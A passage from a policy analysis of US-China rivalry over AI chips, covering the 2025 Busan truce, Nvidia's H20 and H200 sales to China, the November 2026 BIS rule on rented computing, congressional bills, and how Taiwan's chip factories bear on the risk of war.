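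If the warnings were real, misunderstanding explains less of the escalation, because each government went ahead after the other had told it what would provoke a response or what was coming. Each may have taken the other's warning for a bluff, which would fit Fearon's account of failed bargaining.

The strongest evidence for deterrence is how quickly both sides stopped. China had set its rules on foreign-made goods to begin on 1 December and Trump had set his tariff for 1 November, which left time for a deal before either did much damage. Three weeks after the announcements, they exchanged one suspension for another. The effect also lasted. CSIS analysts found in 2026 that, since the Busan talks, Washington had effectively paused all export-control actions that might be seen to affect China, a restraint BIS had never shown in the previous three years.

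It is harder to show that mutual vulnerability alone caused the truce. The agreement also covered tariffs, soybeans, shipping and fentanyl. Lipsky notes that the US Supreme Court was about to hear a case on Trump's tariff powers, which could have weakened his main threat, and the fall in share prices gave him another reason to settle. Mutual vulnerability had also been plain since June but did not prevent the affiliates rule in September, so the evidence that it helped end the escalation is much stronger than the evidence that it restrained either side beforehand.

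The exchange also favoured China in one respect, because the United States suspended a rule that was already in force, while the widest of the Chinese controls had not yet begun. Beijing had found that a sufficiently alarming threat could make Washington suspend a national-security measure, which three years of protests over chips had not done. CSIS's analysts worry that America's allies may be reluctant to adopt costly controls if Washington might trade its own away a few months later.

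Both governments also tried to reduce their own vulnerability rather than keep it as a safeguard. During the trip that ended in Busan, Trump signed agreements on critical minerals with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, and China continued to replace foreign chips and machines. The side that frees itself first will have less to fear from the next confrontation, so the other may prefer to use its leverage while it still has some. This is a milder form of the commitment problem behind preventive war. It applies particularly to China, because its leverage comes from refining, which is easier for other countries to rebuild than advanced lithography is for China.

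The truce was short. The BIS regulation that suspended the affiliates rule would bring it back automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the agency acted again, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. China did not repeal its controls either, and in November 2026 it postponed them again, to January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*.

The bargain gave less protection to countries outside it. In January 2026 China imposed export controls on Japan, which processes Chinese rare earths for American and other manufacturers. CSIS reports that in the first two months China's exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent.

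## The H20 and H200 sales and the November 2026 rule on rented computing

In the second half of 2025, while Washington and Beijing were fighting over subsidiaries and minerals, the Trump administration was trying to sell China more American AI chips. Under the spiral model, looser controls should have eased China's fears and made China easier to deal with. Under the deterrence model, China should have taken the chips and pressed for more. But the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them.

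### The H20 and H200 licences

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall outside the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, after the June agreement on rare earths, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to the deal on magnets, and Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. In August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), the White House agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell in China if the US government got 15 per cent of the sales. The chip had not changed since the spring, so Chinese buyers could see that their supply depended on the trade talks.

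China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July and asked whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia said it did not. According to press reports, officials spent the next few weeks pressing Chinese companies to justify their H20 orders and then to avoid the chip, and in September they told the largest internet companies to stop buying a weaker Nvidia product made for China. In December Senator Mike Rounds, who had just met Jensen Huang, said Nvidia was not selling any chips in China.

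Huang told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips, so America should offer the most competitive ones it could. Days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800 on BIS's performance measure, more than six times the H20's score.

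BIS set out the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that scored below 21,000 and exchanged data with their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order. Independent laboratories in the United States had to check samples from every shipment. This brought chips made in Taiwan through American customs, where the government could collect its share as an import tariff. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.)

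BIS also capped each company's shipments of a chip to China at half the number the company had shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. American buyers were already moving to the newer Blackwell generation, so the cap would stop rising once they stopped buying the H200.

China was again reluctant to accept the chips. Press reports in January said that customs officers had orders to stop H200s at the border. Later reports said that a few large companies had received conditional permission to import them. Beijing seems to have wanted the companies training the most advanced models to get some H200s, and most other buyers to use Chinese chips.

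### Why a rival may refuse a concession

China could benefit even from a licence that Washington may withdraw, because it could buy H200s while the licence lasted and switch to Chinese chips afterwards. Refusing would therefore make sense only if accepting also had some disadvantage for China.

Buying imported chips could delay the growth of China's own chip industry. Suppose imported chips are worth 10 a year to China. Chinese chips are worth 6 a year for their first three years of heavy use and 9 a year after that, because their makers improve only when they have customers. If imports were certain to continue, China should buy them. But suppose Washington will cut them off after two years. If China buys the imports, it gets 10 a year for two years and then 6 a year for three years while its own industry catches up, a total of 38 over five years. If it refuses them, it gets 6 a year for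 three years and then 9 a year for two, a total of 36.

Accepting comes out slightly ahead, but it leaves China with 6 instead of 9 in the fourth and fifth years. If computing power will matter over a third more in those years than it does now, refusing is better. A government that expects a crisis with the United States, or expects AI to become far more powerful, could easily think so. The example assumes that imports take every customer away from Chinese chipmakers. A government that lets only a few companies import can get some of the benefit of foreign chips and still leave its own industry a market, which would explain the selective permissions of January 2026.

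American officials also gave Beijing reasons for suspicion. In July 2025 Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. Press reports said the remark offended Chinese leaders and hardened their line on the H20. Huang has made the same argument in milder terms for years. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) summarises it as saying that sales will make China dependent on American technology. The chips should become less attractive to Chinese planners the more this argument convinces American senators.

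Safeguards raise the same difficulty. Some members of Congress wanted exported chips to report their location so that officials could detect smuggling, and the Chinese regulator cited their proposals when it summoned Nvidia. Location tracking could make a sale more acceptable to US officials, but it would also make Chinese officials less likely to trust the chip.

In November 2026, after Huang had resigned in a scandal and before he returned, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" some chips, including the H200, to China. It still had government approval to ship them, and few Chinese buyers could have planned for losing their supply this way.

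The sales are a poor test of whether Washington could calm the rivalry by giving China what it wanted, because Beijing was not sure it wanted the chips. The timing also doesn't suggest that the sales eased tensions. Washington allowed H20 sales in the summer of 2025, and by October the two countries were in their worst confrontation over export controls so far. The H200 approval came after the Busan truce, so it cannot have produced the truce, and China kept to the truce while restricting purchases of the chip. Beijing seems to have cared more about stopping new controls than about loosening old ones.

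### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also turn down the H200 because they were renting better chips abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of top importers of American AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres there housed the chips, and customers in China used them over the internet. BIS had said in 2023 that exporters could not ship advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it had not said whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it.

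By 2026, renting had become far more important than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated that rented data centres overseas would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports both forecasts, which predate the November rule. The 7 per cent figure is less certain because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

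Renting worked somewhat like the leaks in CoCom's embargo. It gave Chinese developers a way to keep working, which made the ban on sales easier for Beijing to tolerate. But it also left those developers dependent on machines in countries that Washington could pressure.

Washington began applying that pressure before the scandal at Nvidia. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters still needed licences to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that this had been unclear since the Biden administration's global rule was withdrawn. In July, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-centre operators that most of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

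American officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says he learned of the investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed resisted an inspection of some of its chips (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026 (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*).

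Huang resigned that month after revelations of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He has said he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November, at Trump's urging. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, which he had long denied.

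The affair affected policy mainly by weakening the most effective opponent of chip controls. It probably did not produce the rule that BIS released on 16 November, four days after his resignation. The rule was 132 pages long, and officials had been arguing over it for some time. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Bessent had complained about delays at Lutnick's department in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

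### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS used to control where chips went and who received them. It now also restricts what a data centre may do with chips it already owns. Under the main provision, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. If a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips, its operator needs a licence too.

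The limit is a combined score of 12 million for all the chips these customers can use, on the same performance scale that BIS uses for single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. DeepSeek trained its best-known model on 2,048 H800s, which would have a combined score of about 32 million. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a modest service or train a small model, but it needs a licensed data centre for anything like DeepSeek's training run. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large job between neighbouring buildings.

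Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and do not generate anything new. Chinese companies can also keep renting from data centres inside the United States, where Washington could most easily cut them off.

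A second provision, aimed at smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the seller reports each month. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists further requirements for the United Arab Emirates and for chip designers. Designers headquartered anywhere other than Taiwan or a group of close US partner countries cannot get automatic authorisation to have advanced chips made, so those in Israel, for example, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

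BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, but Congress has not passed the bill.

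The agency now maintains that some renting was already illegal. It says its existing rules cover a data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of the centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke those rules to report themselves. This surprised the industry, which had grown up assuming that BIS's silence about renting meant it was legal. Chinese companies had turned to renting because they could not rely on getting licences to buy chips.

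### Why China kept its side of the bargain

After Busan, the two governments had an unwritten bargain in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing to the United States. Such a bargain depends on both governments agreeing about what counts as a breach, and in November 2026 they disagreed. American officials said the rule on rented computing closed loopholes, while China's commerce ministry said it ran counter to understandings between the two leaders. The two governments had disagreed in much the same way about the affiliates rule in September 2025.

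The ministry made a conditional threat of retaliation on 17 November. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, reports that China will take countermeasures "if the US persists" and that the ministry asked for a return to consultation. Trump flew to Shenzhen the next day, and Xi met him at the airport, a very rare step. They held their summit on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Xi said that the two sides should manage disagreements they could not yet resolve and keep them from escalating.

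China could then have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire on 27 November 2026. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports. The tariff truce and the pause on China's wider rare-earth controls already ran until 10 January. So did the American suspension of the affiliates rule, according to PRIA, a site that tracks federal regulations.

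The day after the announcement in Beijing, Washington said it planned new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20 per cent on China. China's restraint over minerals had evidently not led Washington to show much restraint in return. China said it reserved the right to respond.

Several explanations for Beijing's patience fit the evidence. One is that it was trying to protect its relationship with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg in a report carried by NDTV that Trump was Xi's best option because divisions in the administration were driving the new controls. Trump had given some grounds for this view. According to CNA, he had put off tougher chip limits before the trip, and he suggested on Fox News that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. That would restore something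 close to the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. But Trump made the suggestion in an interview and has two years left in office, so Chinese buyers have little reason to rely on it.

Beijing had another reason to wait before restoring its minerals ban. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. China's suspension of the ban expires before the licensing deadline, so Beijing can still threaten to restore it while the threat may affect how strictly officials apply the rule. If Beijing had restored the ban in November, it would have lost that threat before the two leaders' next meeting, planned for December in Miami.

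China also had less to lose from the rule than its angry statement implied, because its chipmakers gain customers when its AI developers lose access to foreign chips. On 17 November shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 per cent respectively, while shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent. One day's trading is weak evidence of the rule's effects, but it matches Beijing's priorities. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said the aim was to wean China off American technology within two or three years, and that the new restrictions might strengthen that effort.

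China can also put pressure on American buyers without formally ending the truce. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America (2026) that the extension covers only restrictions aimed at the United States. Exporters still need ordinary licences, and the ban on sales to American military users remains. Bessent and Greer had complained earlier in November that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they expected. Washington cannot be sure whether Beijing intends such a delay.

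The United States broke the bargain, at least as China understood it, but China has kept its side for two more months. Mutual vulnerability probably explains why neither government did more, since China remembers the damage from the 2025 tariffs and the United States remembers the damage from the magnet shortage. But both governments also have reasons to wait that will expire early in 2027. If the licensing deadline passes and BIS refuses most applications, China will have lost a large source of computing power, and restoring the mineral ban will look less like breaking a working truce.

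### The bills before Congress

Until now presidents have been able to tighten or relax chip controls largely as they liked. Several bills would change that. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes the main ones.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China |
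| Chip Security Act | Require advanced processors to have location tracking |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines, and restrict equipment sales |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over rented computing |

After Huang met Trump, Congress dropped a measure from its 2025 defence bill that would have given American chip buyers priority. The H200 approval followed. In November 2026 the Republican leaders of both chambers spoke in favour of new limits. Democrats had just won control of Congress, starting in January, which gave Republicans a reason to pass their own version first. As of 3 December it was unclear whether the annual defence bill would include any of these measures.

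Fixing the controls in law would stop the president from trading them away, so Beijing could no longer hope to remove one by threatening mineral supplies. Allies would also worry less about adopting controls that Washington might soon drop.

It would also leave the president with less to offer China, which has kept minerals flowing partly in return for a promise of no new chip controls. The president cannot make that promise if he cannot stop Congress from adding them. The MATCH Act matters most here because China finds foreign chipmaking machines hardest to replace. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions were likely to be a "pretty big red line" for China. If Beijing expects the bill to pass regardless of what it does, it has little reason to save its mineral leverage for a later deal.

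A law could in principle also make American concessions more reliable. For example, Congress could let companies sell China any chip two generations behind the best, and bar the president from blocking those sales without a new vote. Chinese buyers could then plan on a supply that did not depend on the president's mood or the state of the trade talks. But none of the four bills would guarantee China access to anything. The AI Overwatch Act would make licences less dependable than they are now, because Congress could block a sale that the president had approved.

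Supporters of the bills can answer that dependable sales would only help China's armed forces and AI developers, and that a clear refusal is better than a licence nobody trusts. Opponents still warn, as Huang did before a House panel on 1 December, against giving Huawei a protected home market, though Beijing's purchasing rules already protect much of that market. American law could make the protection permanent, but repealing the controls would not necessarily bring Chinese customers back.

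## Taiwan's chip factories and the risk of war

Nearly all the American AI chips in these disputes, including the H200, are made in Taiwan, which China claims and has threatened to take by force. Taiwan has governed itself since 1949, and most of its 23 million people want neither a formal declaration of independence nor rule from Beijing. The United States sells Taiwan arms but avoids saying whether it would fight to defend it. China's claim is much older than the chip industry, so the danger of war existed before the rivalry over AI. How much that rivalry adds to the danger depends on whether the chip factories make an attack look more or less attractive to Beijing.

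### What a war or blockade would cost

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depend on which chips are counted. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), an academic paper, gives Taiwan about a fifth of the world's chip output but 90 to 92 per cent of the capacity for processors below 10 nanometres. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62 per cent in 2024 (republished in Insurance Journal, 2026). This lower figure probably includes plants such as Intel's, which mostly make Intel's own processors and could not easily take over Nvidia's orders. Taiwan makes virtually all AI chips, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025).

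The Bloomberg economists estimated the world's losses in the first year of a US-China war over Taiwan, and in a year-long Chinese blockade without a war.

| Fall in GDP in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% (assumed) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

In the model, a war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. The economists started with the missing chips and assumed that factories would cut output in proportion, because a car cannot be finished without every vital component. A blockade would cut production of smartphones and similar electronics by 60 per cent, and of cars and household appliances by 30 per cent. The economists then added lost trade and a fall in financial markets. In the war scenario, all trade between China and the United States stops, and America's allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese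 goods.

These figures are rough. The economists think a few months of fighting is more plausible than a year. Their scenario leaves out nuclear weapons and a Chinese embargo on minerals, though after the events of 2025 an embargo seems almost certain in a war. Stockpiled chips would reduce the losses. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the world would lose more than 15 per cent.

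### The silicon shield

Taiwanese leaders have sometimes argued that the factories protect the island, an idea the journalist Craig Addison named the "silicon shield". The argument is that China and the United States both rely on Taiwanese chips they could not replace for years. An attack would stop production even if no missile hit a factory, since the plants need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts. China would lose so much industry that conquering Taiwan would not be worth it. The United States would lose so much that it would defend the island, and Beijing, expecting this, would have a second reason not to attack.

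China gets about a third of its chips from Taiwan, according to Asia Times, and the blockade estimate suggests that China would lose nearly three times as much, proportionally, as the United States. Whether such a loss would deter Beijing depends on how much it wants Taiwan, which cannot be judged from the size of the chip trade.

The claim about American help is weaker. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States 3.2 per cent of GDP and a war 6.6 per cent, so a president who cared only about the economy that year would do better not to fight. Fighting would also endanger the factories that American forces were trying to protect. But the United States has a longer-term reason to intervene. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a fear that China could take over the plants, cut off the United States and use the chips to modernise its own forces,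 a loss that would last beyond the first year.

Some American analysts reject chips as a reason for war. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) makes this case, and Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify intervening against a nuclear power in its own neighbourhood. Both come from a school that favours fewer American commitments abroad. But American officials have also grown quieter about Taiwan, even as American companies have come to need its chips more. In 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that if deterrence failed, his department would "fight and win". A year later, according to Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean*, he did not raise Taiwan on stage, and when asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale, he said the decision was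 the president's.

Faith in the shield may itself have done harm, since Defense Priorities suggests that it contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. But the opposition party, which controls the legislature, has other reasons for resisting larger defence budgets, and many voters would rather spend the money on social programmes.

### What denial does to the shield

Taiwan's "silicon shield" depends on China losing a great deal if the island's chip factories stop. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have weakened the shield. The controls prevent TSMC from supplying China with the best AI chips, so China would now lose less if TSMC stopped production. The United States would lose much more, because its lead in AI depends on those chips. If Beijing cares about its position relative to Washington, it could therefore gain from stopping production.

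Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and add 100 a year, while Chinese companies have 15 and add 15. After two years the totals are 300 and 45, an American lead of nearly seven to one. Now suppose that Taiwan's factories stop at the start of those two years, and that they had been supplying 90 per cent of new American chips but only 30 per cent of new Chinese ones. After two years the United States has 120 and China has 36. China has less than it would have had in peace, but the American lead has halved to just over three to one. The numbers are invented, but the same thing would happen whenever the United States had a large lead and relied on Taiwan much more than China did.

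This argument works for AI accelerators and for little else. China's phone makers Xiaomi, Vivo and Oppo would lose most of the processors they buy from the American company Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, because TSMC makes them. Only Huawei, which Washington cut off years ago, has its own supply chain. To narrow the gap in computing power, Beijing would have to accept a fall in national income that Bloomberg puts at 8.9 per cent in a blockade and 11 per cent in a war. A government might accept that if it thought AI would decide everything else, but a few years of parity in an ordinary technology would not be worth such a loss.

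China also had a larger stake in TSMC's best chips than sales figures showed, because its developers rented them in foreign data centres. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing could remove much of that stake. Selling H200s to China increases the stake, because in a war Chinese companies would lose the chips they were expecting to receive. Few officials in Washington or Beijing have defended the sales on those grounds.

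### Acting before the lead becomes decisive

If Beijing came to expect a decisive American lead in AI, it would have a motive for preventive war of the kind Fearon described. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that fear of such a lead could push China to speed up its plans for Taiwan, and that China might hope an attack would both achieve unification and slow American AI. Chinese leaders would have to believe that the lead was coming soon and that they could not catch up peacefully. They would also have to believe that losing Taiwan's chips would delay the Americans long enough to matter, and that a war would hurt China less than the American lead would.

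There is little sign that China's leaders expect a decisive lead in AI soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi expects AI to match human intelligence within a few years, and note that China has concentrated on using AI in robots, factories and weapons. The two researchers worry that American talk could change his mind. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, for example, has said neither country can risk the other developing "a decisive advantage". But when Washington moved against rented chips in November 2026, China extended its truce on minerals. It would probably have done more if it thought that access to computing power over the next year would settle the contest.

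An attack on Taiwan would also have to be well timed to prevent American dominance. Chips already in American data centres would keep working after the factories stopped, unlike Japan's fuel in 1941, which was used up as it burned. If American developers were within months of a decisive system, they might finish it with the chips they had. If they were ten years away, they could build new factories first. An attack would do most to stop them in between, when they still needed several more years of new chips. Chinese leaders would have to recognise that period from outside the American laboratories.

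Xi has ordered the Chinese armed forces to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. These dates make a crisis more likely to coincide with rapid progress in AI. But the order does not mean that Xi has decided to invade, and China has less risky ways to slow American AI, such as withholding rare earths or sabotaging data centres.

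### Why chips may count for little in Beijing

China already wanted Taiwan when the island exported sugar rather than chips. In an essay on deterring an invasion, Defense Priorities quotes the analyst Mike Sweeney's view that a battle over Taiwan would be about "the core conception of modern China's soul". *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book by Chinese military academics, treats the island as a core interest on which China cannot compromise. If China's leaders think this way, they would not give up the claim to save their phone industry, or start a war mainly to obtain a chip factory.

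A core interest need not have a deadline, though. McKinney and Harris (2021) recall in *Broken Nest*, an article in a US Army War College journal, that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan could come back in a hundred years, and that he would not want it if America returned it at once. Xi has shown less flexibility. Taiwan's voters have repeatedly elected the party that is warier of Beijing, and many more of them now call themselves Taiwanese than Chinese. A government that sees Taiwan moving away from it has a stronger reason to hurry than any the chip market provides.

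Military risk is probably the main restraint on a Chinese attack. Bloomberg's analysts judged in February 2026 that war was not imminent, because Beijing likely still saw an all-out attack as too risky. Its forces have little combat experience and a record of corruption, and a failed invasion would be a catastrophe for a party that has staked its legitimacy on unification. *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Harris, 2024) raises the concern that this restraint is weakening. China once lacked the means to conquer the island quickly, so almost no other deterrent was needed.

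Published war games give some idea of how a war over Taiwan might go. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham of CSIS and MIT ran a game 24 times, each starting with a Chinese landing in 2026, and varied conditions such as how much Japan helped. In most versions, American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The same researchers tested a blockade in 26 games for *Lights Out?* (2025). They found that it was not a low-risk alternative to invasion, because both sides faced pressure to escalate that neither could easily contain.

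Each game began after China had chosen to act, so the games provide evidence about the fighting but can't show whether chips would have influenced the choice. The invasion results also conflict with McKinney and Harris's judgement that China could probably overrun Taiwan even against American forces. They cite a Chinese analyst with navy connections, who told them that China was aiming to win in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 to respond, but this is one man's account of a planning target. The games used explicit assumptions about missiles, ships and bases, so their results are easier to check than his account, though different assumptions could reverse them.

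Even a successful invasion might not give China working factories. TSMC's plants depend on foreign machines, parts and materials, and they would also need engineers willing to work for an occupier. Japan in 1941, by contrast, could hope to pump oil from any wells it captured. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, points out that China would have a much better reason to invade if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, because it could then reach the technological frontier at once by seizing the plants.

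Some people in China talk about taking the factories. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a research centre close to the government, said in a 2022 speech that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia. She also complained that the company was moving production to the United States. Chen does not make policy, but she linked sanctions to military action more directly than Chinese officials do in public.

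### Threatening to destroy the factories

McKinney and Harris proposed deterring China from invading Taiwan by making the island not worth taking. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, and would plan with the United States to evacuate the engineers who run them. It would also prepare missiles to hit chip factories on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while the United States organised an embargo on chip sales to China. Carrying out these measures would halt China's high-technology industry during the war. Sweden similarly threatened to destroy its iron mines to deter Germany in the Second World War.

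They thought this was safer than threatening a war between nuclear powers, and they combined it with reassurance. Washington would state clearly that it did not support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing would not think that waiting meant losing the island for ever. Critics usually discuss the demolition and ignore the reassurance.

Taiwan's threat to destroy its own chip factories would deter Beijing only if Beijing believed it. Chips provide about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), and a government facing defeat might hesitate to wreck its people's livelihood when the threat had already failed to prevent an invasion. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once someone had confirmed an invasion.

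The mechanism could make a crisis more dangerous. If China wanted the factories intact, it would have to attack by surprise and cut communications first, so that it could capture them before the charges went off. Suppose it values the island at 10 and working factories at another 1, and has a 40 per cent chance of taking them intact in a surprise attack but only 10 per cent after weeks of tension. Surprise then adds 0.3 to the expected value of attacking. That is small compared with the value of the island, but it adds to a military reason for haste, since most of the American aircraft lost in the CSIS invasion games were destroyed on the ground, like Jervis's bombers on an open airfield.

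Taiwan would also have to fly out the engineers before the airports closed, while a settlement was still possible, and Beijing could take the evacuation as a sign that Taipei had decided on war. Officials would have to decide what counted as an invasion when Chinese ships and aircraft constantly exercise nearby. They might lose contact with the plants if they waited for certainty, but acting too early would destroy the country's main industry in response to an exercise. The missiles aimed at Shanghai would be another target for China to strike first.

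The proposal's assumption that China would suffer more than its rivals from the loss of TSMC is also out of date. China can no longer buy the company's best AI chips, so demolishing the factories would harm American AI companies in just the way that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick fear Beijing might want.

Taiwanese officials rejected the idea as unnecessary. According to Tom's Hardware, the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's intelligence agency, said China could not make leading-edge chips in captured plants without foreign equipment and pure materials. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, similarly told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on a constant connection with suppliers abroad. When an American congressman raised the idea of blowing up TSMC in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate it.

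The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan would need its chips to make missiles during the war, and favours an embargo on China, which would not require wiring factories for demolition. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan. This would do less harm than explosives, but it would give an attacker a reason to cut the island's cables early.

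The official answer is persuasive about the first few years. If captured plants would not work anyway, blowing them up would add little to deterrence, and Beijing would have little reason to rush in to save them. But the answer may overstate the case over a longer period, because China is already trying to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machines and could learn a great deal from dozens of finished ones, even if those machines never made another chip.

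### What Arizona changes

TSMC announced its first advanced American plant, near Phoenix, in 2020 as a $12 billion project. Its American commitments have since reached $265 billion. One factory is in mass production and a second should follow in the third quarter of 2027, according to Boursorama's *Trump va donner le coup d'envoi des travaux d'extension de TSMC*, a Reuters report in French. TSMC plans 12 plants for making and packaging chips on the site. At the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026, Trump put TSMC's commitments at $365 billion. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that the company stood by $265 billion.

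Washington wants to move chipmaking out of Taiwan faster than Taiwan will allow. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in early 2026 that the world could not have all its chipmaking "80 miles from China", and that he wanted 40 per cent of leading-edge manufacturing in the United States before the administration left office. Evertiq's *Taiwan pushes back on US calls to relocate semiconductor capacity* (2026) reports that Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called it "impossible" to move 40 per cent of the island's capacity, which is a slightly different measure from Lutnick's. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes another version of the goal, in which American plants would meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips.

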